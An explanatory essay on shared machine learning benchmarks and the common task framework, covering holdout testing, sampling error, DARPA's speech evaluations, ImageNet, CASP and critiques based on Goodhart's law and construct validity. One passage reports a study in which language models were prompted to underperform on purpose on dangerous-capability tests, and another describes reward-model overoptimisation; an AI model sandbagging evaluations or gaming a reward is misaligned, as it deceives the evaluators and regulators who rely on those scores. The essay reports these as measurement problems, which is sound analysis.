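# Shared benchmarks and the common task framework: how they correct research claims and how they mislead

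## What a common task is and what a score can show

In the common task framework, many research groups work on one defined task with shared data, and a neutral referee scores them all by one rule. The framework spread through machine learning from the late 1980s, with the US defence research agency DARPA as an early sponsor. A task, a set of test data and a scoring rule together make a benchmark, and benchmarks now decide much of what the field believes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which examines how far such tests can support scientific conclusions, uses the phrase "iron rule" for the custom that a new method earns acceptance largely by beating the best earlier score on a relevant benchmark. The custom has reached other sciences too. The paper counts the 2024 Nobel Prize that John Jumper shared, for predicting protein structures, as the first for benchmark-driven research.

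Supporters value the common task framework because it quickly exposes false claims. Critics say it also leads to false claims, because people easily misinterpret high scores. Which effect is larger depends on the task and on how people interpret the scores.

### The three ingredients

The computational linguist Mark Liberman named the common task framework, and the statistician David Donoho, in *50 Years of Data Science*, broke it into three ingredients. The first is a public training dataset, which lists some measurements and the right answer (the label) for each observation. The second is a set of enrolled competitors, who all use that dataset to try to infer a rule for predicting the label. The third is a scoring referee, which runs each submitted rule on test data that no competitor can see and automatically reports the score.

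The best-known example is a contest that Netflix began in 2006. The company released roughly 100 million ratings that nearly 500,000 subscribers had given to 17,770 films, and offered a grand prize of $1 million for predicting about three million ratings it had kept back. It used half of the withheld ratings to compute a running leaderboard, a public ranking of submissions by score, and the other half to pick the winner. The contest lasted nearly three years and drew 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams, according to the textbook chapter *Datasets*. Teams could tune their entries to the leaderboard's ratings, but any gains that came from luck would not carry over to the ratings that decided the prize.

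Many benchmarks have no independent referee. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998, came with 10,000 test images that anyone could use, and Yann LeCun, one of its creators, kept an informal leaderboard on his own website. Researchers who use a benchmark like this still share a task, but they score their own models, so the reliability of a result depends on how well they avoid tuning those models to the test images.

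When a common task has a referee, the way competitors submit their entries affects how much they know about the test data. *Competition platforms* (Ustyuzhanin and Carlens, 2024), a survey of the websites that host machine learning contests, describes two methods. Competitors may submit predictions, in which case they have usually seen the test inputs but not the answers. Or they may submit code, which the platform runs on data they have never seen, so they know less about what the test examples look like. Ustyuzhanin and Carlens also note that Donoho's recipe applies beyond labelled data. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, an environment takes the place of the dataset.

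Tests of language models and of agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks over many steps) rely on a harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory and grades its output. Two laboratories can put the same questions to the same model and report different scores because one harness allows a calculator or a second attempt. A leaderboard score listed under a model's name is therefore a result for the model and harness together.

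### Holding data back

Scoring on hidden test data is an application of the holdout method. The researcher splits the available examples into a training set, used to build the system, and a test set (or holdout), used only for scoring. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, summarizes the procedure as splitting the data, building models under the rule that "Anything goes on the training set", and ranking them on the test set.

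The test set is used to detect overfitting, which means fitting the chance features of particular examples instead of the pattern behind them. A program that merely stored every training example would score 100% on those examples but would have no answer for the new examples in the test set. With a test set, a referee can also compare results without understanding the methods or deciding whether the theories behind them are right. Careful teams set aside a further portion of the data, the validation set, for choosing among versions of their own system, so that they use the test set only at the end.

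A dispute over reproducing a result led to what may be the first use of a train-test split. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky, at Bell Labs, scanned 1,800 handwritten letters and digits from 50 writers, tried one of Woody Bledsoe's methods on them, and announced that they could not reproduce his results. Bledsoe found their numbers lower than he expected and asked for the data, which Highleyman mailed to him on punch cards. Bledsoe built his system on 40 of the writers, tested it on the other 10, and got an error rate of about 60%. Chao Kong Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation, then used the same split and got 41.7%. Hardt and Recht (2021) tell the story at length in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*. It has most of what people like about shared tests: a doubtful claim, one dataset, and two error rates that anyone could compare.

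The split protects against overfitting only while the test set is not used to build the system, and a leaderboard makes that hard to maintain. Competitors learn something about the test examples from each score and use it to decide what to try next. Hardt and Recht quote a 1973 textbook by Richard Duda and Peter Hart that called this "training on the testing data". The modern term is adaptive overfitting, which means fitting the chance features of a test set because earlier scores on it guided later choices. Textbooks advise locking the test set away until the end, but Hardt and Recht note that popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations. How quickly this should make a test set unreliable is a mathematical question.

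The holdout method also assumes that the training and test examples come from the same source. The government data used to make MNIST broke this assumption. Its training digits came from about two thousand Census Bureau employees and its test digits from five hundred high-school students. If a program did badly on that test, nobody could tell from the score alone whether it had overfitted or had not been trained on teenagers' handwriting. A systematic difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it is now used on is called distribution shift. MNIST's creators removed it by mixing the two groups' digits and splitting them again.

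A broader worry is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop measuring well once people optimise for it. Hardt lists it among the standard complaints about benchmarks, since teams compete to raise their leaderboard scores. Adaptive overfitting is one way the measure can fail. Another is for a team to build a system around some quirk in how the test's creators wrote their questions. That system would keep its score on new questions by the same people but lose it on questions by other people.

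### Sampling error, and why the same examples help

Even with a perfect split, a score is measured on a sample, so another 10,000 images from the same source would give a slightly different accuracy. If a model gets a fraction *p* of all such images right and the test set holds *n* of them, the standard error, or typical error, of the measured accuracy is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). An interval of about two standard errors on each side of the measured accuracy will contain the true figure roughly 95% of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples.

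Bledsoe's ten test writers supplied 360 characters. At error rates like his and Chow's, the formula gives an uncertainty of about plus or minus 5 percentage points. The true uncertainty was larger because characters by the same writer resemble each other, but Chow's lead of 18 points is still well beyond it. Modern benchmarks are far bigger, but more systems compete on them, and the leads are often fractions of a point.

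Suppose two models take a test of 10,000 images. Model A gets 93.0% right and model B gets 93.4%. Each score has a 95% interval of about plus or minus 0.5 points, so the intervals overlap. The usual formula for comparing two independent percentages divides the difference by its standard error, which gives a z value of 1.1 here. Researchers conventionally look for a value of about 2 before calling a difference real, so by this test B's lead could easily be luck.

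But the two percentages are not independent, because both models saw the same images. Here is how their answers line up:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 9,170 | 130 |
| Model A wrong | 170 | 530 |

The 9,170 images that both models got right and the 530 that both got wrong don't help us choose between the models, so McNemar's test uses only the 300 on which they disagree. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to be right on any of these, and B would be right on about 150, with a standard deviation of 8.7. B was right on 170, which is about 2.3 standard deviations more than expected (z ≈ 2.3). A gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about once in fifty tries, so the difference is probably real.

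The paired test can detect smaller differences because the models tend to fail on the same images. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have disagreed on nearly 1,270 images, and a net lead of 40 would be weak evidence that one model is better. When both models are tested on the same examples, a blurred photograph or a wrong label hurts both alike, so it cancels out of the comparison.

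This is a strong argument for using one common test set instead of having each group collect its own sample by a published procedure, as many other sciences do. *Datasets* rejects that alternative because even a very careful attempt to collect a second sample in the same way shifts the distribution enough to make comparing results from different samples hopeless.

Among fifty pairs of equally good models, about one should show a gap with a z of 2.3 or more by chance, so the result is weaker evidence if someone picked the pair after seeing its gap. The calculation also accounts only for chance in which images were chosen for the test. Training the same two designs again from different random starting points would change both scores, so a researcher who wants to conclude that B's method is better, and not just this trained copy, has to repeat the training.

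### Three claims a score may support

People use a result like this one to support claims of very different strength. The most modest claim is that B got 40 more of these 10,000 images right than A did, under this harness and scoring rule. Anyone with the two sets of answers can check this count, and it can be wrong only because of a bug, a mislabelled image or an unequal set-up.

A stronger claim is that B would also beat A on fresh data of the same kind. The paired test is evidence about this claim only if the images are roughly a random draw from the source and neither model was shaped by earlier scores on them. Adaptive overfitting breaks the second condition. So does contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data or within its reach during the test. The z value will not reveal either problem, because its formula assumes the test set is fresh.

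"The same kind" is also hard to define precisely. Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled photographs, following the original procedures as closely as they could. *Datasets* reports that every model's accuracy dropped on the new tests, but the models that did better on the old tests mostly did better on the new ones too. A benchmark's ranking of models can therefore hold on fresh data even when its accuracy figures do not.

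The strongest claim is that a model with a high score has the ability in the benchmark's name, such as recognising images, reasoning or writing software. Whether that claim holds depends on construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the ability or property it is named after. In ImageNet's classification test, 118 of the 1,000 categories are breeds of dog and only three are kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). A model that does well has learned to tell spaniels apart, but its score doesn't show how much it has learned about seeing in general. Adding more test images of the same sort would reduce sampling error without resolving that question.

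The lasting disputes about benchmark results are over whether a result would hold on new data and whether the score measures what it is named for. Researchers seldom argue for long over how many test items a system got right.

Alignment research quickly raises the question of what a score measures. The field tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Some of this work develops training methods, such as rewarding a model for answers that people rate highly. Some of it searches a model's outputs or internal workings for signs of deception. A typical claim is that a certain kind of training makes a model more honest. To test that, someone must write questions and decide which answers count as honest. An honest model and a model that has only learned what honest answers look like could then get the same score.

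## The case for shared tests: they settle disputes quickly

Mark Liberman, David Donoho, Benjamin Recht and Moritz Hardt all defend the common task framework, mainly because it settles disputes quickly. Every field produces wrong ideas, but a field with a shared test identifies them sooner, even if their proponents never concede. Liberman's main evidence comes from speech recognition and machine translation, which lacked such tests and lost their funding.

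### Pierce's attack

In 1966 a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by John R. Pierce, a Bell Labs executive, found that machine translations were poor and suggested more basic research in linguistics. According to *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works* (Liberman, 2015), American funders inferred that machine translation was not worth funding, and US money for it disappeared for more than twenty years.

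In a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, Pierce accused speech recognition researchers of attracting money with glamour and deceit. He also criticised their methods. The typical researcher, he wrote, built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody learned anything clear from it: "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." According to *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of the IBM speech researcher, the letter did even more damage than the committee's report. Most American companies and universities left the field or retreated to very limited problems, such as recognising isolated words from one speaker.

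DARPA, then called ARPA, funded a speech understanding project in the early 1970s, and there are conflicting accounts of how it ended. Liberman says that people saw it as a failure and that the agency cut it off after three years. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalled a six-year project that was declared a success because it had "met its goals".

Jelinek also objected to how the project's members measured their task's difficulty. They used the average number of words that could come next at each point in their artificial grammar. His group at IBM used perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the grammar's entropy (a measure of how unpredictable its sentences are). Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a recogniser has to choose between. By his figures, the ARPA task had a perplexity of 2 and IBM's had 7, so the same accuracy would have meant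 much less on ARPA's task. He was a rival recalling events more than thirty years later, and the exact numbers may be off. But with different tasks and measures of difficulty, the two groups had no way to tell whose system was better.

### DARPA's answer, and who deserves the credit

In 1985 Charles Wayne, on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency, designed a speech recognition programme meant to withstand Pierce's criticism. A neutral agency would score every system by one metric on shared data, so a good demonstration would not be enough. Participants also had to reveal their methods to DARPA and each other when the results came out.

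The neutral agency was the National Bureau of Standards, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988. Its staff wrote the scoring software and released it at the start of the project. The organisers also worked out a detailed evaluation plan with the researchers and published it along with data for training and practice tests, but they held back the data for the official evaluations.

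Liberman thinks DARPA's main motive at first was to persuade sceptics that the programme would avoid glamour and deceit. A speaker at the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011) likewise said the evaluations began as a safeguard against fraud and turned out to be very good at spreading technical knowledge.

Few people welcomed the shared tests. Pierce's followers said you can't turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure, and researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade. But DARPA could now fund the work, and its officials could see progress from one evaluation to the next. Researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour. Liberman reports that none of the 34 presentations at a 1983 meeting on applied language processing used a published dataset or a formal metric. He shows how far the practice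 had spread by 2010 with that year's main computational linguistics conference, where all 274 presentations used published data and published evaluation methods.

*Emerging trends* (Church, 2017), a tribute to Wayne, credits him with restarting the funding by introducing the emphasis on evaluation. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021), a critique of how the field uses benchmarks, gives Fred Jelinek a leading part and says that he named the framework. That paper is not reliable on every detail of this history, since it calls Pierce "Wendell", and Donoho credits Liberman with naming the framework.

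Liberman's obituary of Jelinek gives the most detailed account. Jelinek's group at IBM, where he worked from 1972, compared algorithms on fixed training and test sets with automatic scoring. Wayne adopted the idea for DARPA's new programme in 1986 and extended it to competition between research groups. In his own memoir, Jelinek does not claim credit for the DARPA evaluations. He recalls asking Wayne's boss in 1987 for a large shared collection of text, a request that led to the Linguistic Data Consortium.

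The laboratory practice came from Jelinek, and Wayne turned it into a public contest with an outside referee. The shared test is older than their work, since Bill Highleyman was mailing his handwritten characters to rivals by 1959.

### How a shared test shortens a dispute

In the 1970s, anyone who doubted a claim about a speech recogniser had to get the recordings, agree with the claimant on what counted as an error, rebuild the system from a written description and find a rival system to compare it with. Wayne's programme did most of this work in advance. The organisers chose the data and the metric, so a claimant could not pick easy recordings, and everyone took the same test, so nobody could pick a weak rival for comparison. That removes the argument over whether the test was fair, which is often the longest part of a dispute.

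Face recognition research had the same problem. Raji and colleagues quote NIST's report on a face recognition programme that began in 1993. The organisers wrote that, before the programme, researchers had reported results on a common set of images for only a few algorithms, so nobody could make an informed comparison.

Shared tests also make claims easier to check. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) uses the term "frictionless reproducibility" for a field in which repeating someone else's result takes almost no human effort. This becomes possible when researchers share their data, share code that others can rerun exactly, and compete on defined problems with a public leaderboard. In *Metascience of Pull Requests*, Recht (2025) lists the same practices and calls them powerful tools for reducing uncertainty. He complains that many people around machine learning would rather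 invent more statistical tests than find out why these practices work so well.

Donoho contrasts shared tests with an older standard, under which authors published some of their code and data and described the rest. Anyone who tried to repeat the work ran into undocumented steps, and a failed attempt proved little because the mistake might have been theirs. Researchers therefore tended to distrust all results but their own. If a sceptic can rerun the original experiment within minutes, a failure is much better evidence against the claim.

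He argues that a field needs all three practices. The Netflix contest had shared data and a leaderboard, but the teams did not generally share their code, so others could not build on it. Much exploratory data analysis has shared data and code but no defined task, so there is no single number that a large community wants to improve. In clinical research, patient data is often private.

A shared test also lets outsiders check a claim without their own data or the claimant's cooperation. Speech and translation data were expensive to produce, and even IBM was looking for ways to share the cost. In 1989 it donated its matched English and French texts of Canadian parliamentary debates to a public collection. Liberman reports that many groups joined the DARPA evaluations without funding because they found taking part so valuable. Each new group had a reason to try to beat the best result, so a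 weak claim was less likely to stand for long.

Finally, researchers can drop a losing method without anyone having to concede. Jelinek's group had hoped that information about parts of speech would improve its predictions of the next word. It didn't, and the group moved on. *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021) describes the same thing across a whole field. At the main computational linguistics conferences in 1990, very few papers used statistics, but a decade later nearly all of them did. A decade is much longer than a scoring round, but it is quick for a field to change its basic approach. Liberman's explanation is that programs on a common task all have to interpret the same ambiguous evidence, which makes the task a kind of gambling game, and statistical methods do well at such games.

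Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives a less happy account, in which DARPA's first speech benchmark, in 1987, helped bring on a 25-year AI winter by showing that the best AI systems could not beat "dumb" statistical methods. That may describe other parts of AI, but it does not fit speech and language, where DARPA's funding grew to cover text retrieval, summarisation and machine translation. In both accounts, statistical methods did better.

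These are plausible reasons why shared tests should help, but the history alone can't prove that they caused the progress. Liberman lists other reasons why language technology improved, including the growth of digital text, better statistical methods and faster computers. He thinks the change in research culture was probably more important than any of these, but he has no comparison field that got the text and the computers without the tests. Donoho's evidence is that contests took face, fingerprint, iris, voice and text recognition from poor results to human-level ones over several decades, using different techniques, before deep learning arrived.

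### Two contests that changed minds

Neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units, had been through two waves of enthusiasm by the 1990s. According to Church and Liberman, researchers then turned to statistical methods with mathematics that was easier to work with. A few people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, kept working on neural networks while they were unfashionable. Colleagues told Church and Liberman that the field had been slow to see their merits because it had no way to check whether they were a good idea.

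The ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in labelling photographs, provided a shared test. An entry could make five guesses for each image and scored an error if none was right. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered an eight-layer neural network now known as AlexNet. Their error rate was 15.3% and the runner-up's was 26.2%. Some of the gap came from extra training images, but the team got 16.4% without them. The test was large enough that sampling error was a small fraction of a point, so luck could not explain a lead of about ten points.

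Opinion changed within a year. Google hired Hinton in 2013, and the contest's organisers reported that the vast majority of that year's entries used the same general kind of network. Competitors in the next round started from the winning design, so nobody had to persuade supporters of the older methods one at a time.

The test had to be large enough to reveal the difference. Raji and colleagues note that ImageNet, when it was created, had 20 times as many categories and 100 times as many images as the most popular benchmarks of the time. Neural networks with millions of adjustable connections need many examples, so a smaller contest might well have left the old opinion unchanged.

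Donoho also doubts that the result proved as much as people thought. He says researchers now know of other designs that are easier to explain, need far less computation, and could have produced the same improvement in 2012. He suggests that if someone had entered one of those, the investment might have gone to it instead. The contest identified the best entry and showed that the older methods were far behind, but it could not show that deep networks were the only way to beat them.

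The other famous case is protein structure prediction. A protein is a chain of chemical units that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists had wanted for decades to predict the shape from the sequence of units. The alternative, laboratory experiment, can take months or years. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested these predictions roughly every two years. Its organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have recently worked out but not yet made public, so competitors cannot look up the answers. This is an unusually strong holdout because the test data is new each time.

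Progress was gradual for most of CASP's history, and few biologists would have trusted a prediction in place of an experiment for a protein unlike any already solved. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, won in 2018 with AlphaFold, which still fell well short of experimental accuracy. At the 2020 contest its successor, AlphaFold 2, had a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, against 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. John Moult, who helped found CASP, said the problem was in some sense solved, and he and the other organisers took that view of single protein chains as soon as they had the results. DeepMind's John Jumper won a Nobel Prize for this work four years later.

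Donoho thinks DeepMind's victory deserves only part of the credit for better protein structure predictions. CASP had followed the practices he recommends for three decades, gradually improving the predictions, before DeepMind arrived with overwhelming computing resources. A contest of this kind does not show whether the winner had a better idea or a bigger budget. That hardly matters to a biologist deciding whether to trust a predicted structure, but it matters a good deal to a researcher deciding which idea to pursue next.

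### The mistake that made machine learning

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Researchers ignored the advice to lock test sets away and put theirs on the internet for anyone to use. By textbook standards this should have ruined the results, but Hardt says the benchmarks worked anyway. He accepts that they drove the deep learning advances of the 2010s, but he thinks this is only an observation made with hindsight, and that nobody had worked out in advance why it should happen.

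He answers that the rankings of the ImageNet era held up surprisingly well on other datasets even though the scores did not, the same pattern Recht and colleagues saw in their rebuilt test sets. He therefore calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

This makes the case for shared tests narrower but easier to believe. Most disputes between researchers are about which method is better, and a ranking is enough to settle those. Hinton's case holds whether AlexNet's true error was 15% or 20%, provided the older methods would have done worse on the same photographs. But a ranking can't correct a mistaken claim about how well a system will work for its users. A hospital that wants to know how often a program will misread an X-ray needs an accurate score.

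### What the advocates concede

Advocates of the framework are more careful than the slogan about glamour and deceit, which can make it sound like a cure for all bad science. Liberman puts "(almost)" in the title of his talk. He says that error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year, then level off at a point that depends on the task and data quality. He also says that most progress comes from many small improvements, and that a 1% gain is worth celebrating. He recommends the method for what he calls "algorithmic analysis of the natural world", such as predicting the course of Alzheimer's disease, but expects the idea to horrify most scientists.

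Donoho also concedes that some competitions are so close that a set of random tweaks can win by chance. If the winner keeps the method secret, as some DARPA challenges allowed, the field learns little from the result. A win becomes knowledge when other researchers inspect the method and build on it, and he warns that people impressed by contests may forget this.

He also admits that frictionless research restricts what researchers can claim. They report how a specific program performed on a specific public dataset by a specific measure, and they give up most discussion of what would happen under other conditions. He thinks the gain in certainty is worth it, but many scientific questions, including most about causes, are about those other conditions.

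Easy sharing can spread a method quickly without showing that it is the best one, as one of Donoho's own examples shows. Seurat, a software package for analysing gene activity in single cells, soon became nearly compulsory in its field. Donoho examined the competing packages and concluded that Seurat spread because it was the easiest to adopt and made attractive plots, almost regardless of anything else. He describes no contest in which it beat its rivals. Researchers still need a competitive test to find out which method is best.

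Recht points out that researchers can learn only a limited amount from a language model if they don't know what data it was trained on. Hardt thinks the stable rankings of the ImageNet era do not extend to language model tests that combine many tasks.

Hardt concedes the most about benchmarks in general. Besides Goodhart's law, he lists the complaints that benchmarks narrow research, repeat social biases, rely on badly paid workers to label the data and favour large technology companies, and he writes that "All of this is true."

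## The case against: a good score need not mean what it names

Of the complaints that Hardt accepts, critics use Goodhart's law most. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025), a commentary on benchmarking culture, credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the best-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

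Goodhart described a tendency, but Strathern's wording allows no exceptions. Read literally, it means that no leaderboard is a good measure. That would include CASP, where teams competing for a high score produced useful protein structures. Whether the law threatens a particular benchmark depends on how its score diverges from its goal.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They describe four variants, regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

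Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary error. Manheim and Garrabrant write the measure as *M* = *G* + noise, where *G* is the goal, so anyone who picks the highest *M* tends to pick a lucky error along with a good system. Suppose twenty teams submit models that would each get exactly 90% right on unlimited data, and a referee tests them all on 3,600 examples. The standard error of each score is √(0.9 × 0.1/3,600), or 0.5 percentage points. Any one model's score is about as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of twenty independent scores is, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the true value, or about 0.9 points here. The leaderboard would show a winner at roughly 90.9%, even though that model is no better than the other nineteen.

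The excess shrinks when models fail on the same examples, as models A and B did earlier. If all twenty models' mistakes overlapped as much as theirs, the winner's score would be about 0.45 points too high.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that only an exact measure avoids this effect, but *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of unsolved problems about artificial agents, treats it as probably the easiest variant to beat, since a statistician who knows the size of the error can discount a top score in advance. Netflix got the same protection without any calculation by using separate ratings to choose the winner.

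The kind of error also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) mathematically analyzes the same simple model, a goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the effect is very weak, and picking high scores still picks good systems. If very large errors are common enough, and more common than exceptional quality, the relationship reverses among the top scores, and a higher score goes with a worse system. Sampling error on a test of thousands of items is close to a bell curve. Contamination could be closer to the second kind, because most entries may gain little from leaked answers while a few gain a great deal.

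In extremal Goodhart, a score tracked the goal over the range where people first looked, but optimisation has pushed the system outside that range, where the relationship may not hold. For example, a high bar exam mark is some evidence of legal skill in human candidates, because people usually earn it by studying law for years. A language model can earn the same mark by a different route. Exam questions also differ from lawyers' daily work. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a European Commission Joint Research Centre review of about 100 critiques, cites the objection that exams overemphasise what language models are good at.

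Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises a score by changing something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example with a reward model, a program trained to imitate people's ratings. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, the reward model may learn to rate longer answers higher. A developer who optimises for its ratings will then get longer answers that are no better, and a benchmark that uses the model as its grader would record this as an improvement.

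In the adversarial variant, other people act on the measure to serve their own goals. Eriksson and colleagues report that recipes for scoring well on particular benchmarks circulate widely online. People can also push a score down. In a 2024 study that they describe, researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. A developer might want to do this to escape regulation, and the low score would be falsely reassuring.

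Defenders can reply that none of this shows how fast a measure decays. Optimising a score does harm only where there is an easier way to raise it than improving the system, and on a well-guarded test there may not be one. A fresh test set also deals with lucky winners and leaked answers, but it doesn't help with the lawyer's exam, because new questions of the same kind would have the same fault.

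### From a score to an ability

An honestly obtained score can still mislead, as with an X-ray program that Eriksson and colleagues describe. The program detected collapsed lungs with high accuracy. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, and most of the positive training images showed patients who already had one. The program had learned to spot the drain, which doesn't help the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they don't have one yet. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%. A test set from the same records would also include many patients with drains, so testing on held-out data would not reveal the problem.

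Raji and colleagues raise the same objection to benchmarks that claim to measure general ability. They took their title from a Sesame Street storybook in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms are an odd assortment, including one for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They think benchmarks such as GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a collection of nine language tasks, have the same fault. GLUE's creators assembled tasks from whatever data was available, with no theory of what understanding a language involves, and others then treated gains in the average score as progress towards understanding in general.

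Raji and colleagues see this as a departure from the common task framework. DARPA's speech and translation tasks were narrow and practical, and a system that transcribes speech accurately has done what its users wanted. "Language understanding" has no such clear limits, and they argue that such vague goals let people use benchmarks to promote the glamour and deceit that Pierce complained about.

Raji and colleagues do not deny that benchmarks are useful, and the idea behind GLUE was reasonable. A person who knows a language can use it for any task that involves language, so a system that applies what it learned on one task to another has shown something broader than skill at either. They accept that this could be a well-defined kind of generalisation, but they object to treating success on a few convenient tasks as success at language as a whole.

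Timo Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka, in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, spell out what that inference needs. With enough independent test examples that had no influence on the model, a score is a sound estimate of performance on further examples from the same source. This is a good reply to the broader attacks on benchmarks, because such a score supports a claim about performance, and a comparison with rivals, without any theory of intelligence. Any larger conclusion needs further assumptions, and these differ with the conclusion:

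- Engineers who treat an ImageNet score as progress in classifying images must assume that the test represents that task well and that other reasonable tests of it would agree.
- A government that chooses a forecasting system by its score on WeatherBench, a test of global weather prediction, must assume that the score reflects the consequences of decisions based on the forecasts.
- The Fragile Families Challenge asked competitors to predict events in young people's lives, and every entry did badly. Anyone who concludes that such events are inherently unpredictable must first rule out a sample that was too small or a cause that nobody measured.

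The last case shows that low scores can mislead too. A benchmark alone does not establish that no system can do a task.

Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the intended conclusion, listing the assumptions it needs, gathering evidence on each, and then narrowing the conclusion to fit the evidence. Few benchmark creators do all of this. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

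These figures are based on what the creators wrote, so a benchmark could be valid even if its paper never argued the point, and an argument in a paper could be weak. When two reviewers judged the same paper, they agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, generally valid as a measure of the grade-school maths it is named for, and doubted it only where people used it to make claims about logical reasoning.

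Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks that ranked models unreliably or barely separated them, then grouped the rest by the concept each was supposed to measure. If benchmarks measure the concepts they name, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but the results often did not fit this pattern.

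The researchers also tried to predict whether each model would get each question right, using either one ability estimate for a pair of benchmarks or a separate estimate for each. Separate estimates should help if the two benchmarks measure different abilities. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate estimates improved the prediction by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks.

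Sharing a format, such as multiple choice or free answers that a language model grades, increased agreement between benchmarks about twice as much as sharing a concept did. Some benchmarks also seemed to be mislabeled. BBQ, a test of social bias, has questions like this: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A prejudiced model might answer John, but so might one that reasons carelessly. Models' accuracy on BBQ tracked their scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their scores on other bias benchmarks.

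Part of this has an innocent explanation. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a single general ability may drive many scores. If newer models are better at nearly everything, knowledge and reasoning scores will rise together even when each benchmark measures the right thing, much as height and weight rise together in children. That explanation works less well for the effect of format. Their results also include a success, in the pairing of refusal benchmarks, which reward models for declining harmful requests, with over-refusal benchmarks, which penalise them for declining harmless ones. For these pairs, separate ability figures improved the prediction by 0.062, more than for any other pairing. The over-refusal tests were designed to measure something specific that the refusal tests missed, and they seem to do so.

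### How the choice of tasks picks the winner

Even if every test in a collection is valid, someone has to choose which tests to include. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argue that this choice can matter as much as the quality of the methods. They took the scores of about 55 models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, and recalculated the ranking for each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. Depending on the set, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different top threes, counting order.

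SuperGLUE's creators could have published any of those 70 versions, and researchers would have celebrated a different winner. Using a plain average is also a choice. It favours all-round models over one that excels at a single task, although a user may need only that task. Timing also matters, because a new method has to work well with the tricks that people already use on a benchmark when the method appears.

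The calculation is less damaging than the word "lottery" suggests. Only six of the 55 models ever came first, so the other 49 lost whichever tasks were chosen. Most of the models were variations on one design, and almost any change to a test will reorder models that perform about equally well. A lead as large as AlexNet's would have survived most reasonable choices of task. The result does undermine the common claim that a new variant is better because its average is slightly higher.

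Dehghani and colleagues themselves credit shared benchmarks with incredible progress. They also found that when a field has no agreed test, as in research on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, researchers have more freedom to choose datasets and scoring rules that suit their own method. Dehghani and colleagues call this rigging the lottery. A fixed test may be arbitrary, but it applies the same datasets and scoring rules to every method.

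### Does a shared test narrow a field?

Once a method has won, more people tune it and adapt it to new problems, and its scores improve further. Dehghani and colleagues accept this as a legitimate way to make progress, but ask what the same money, computing and talent would have achieved with a different kind of model. A leaderboard cannot show that, because it records only the systems that people chose to build.

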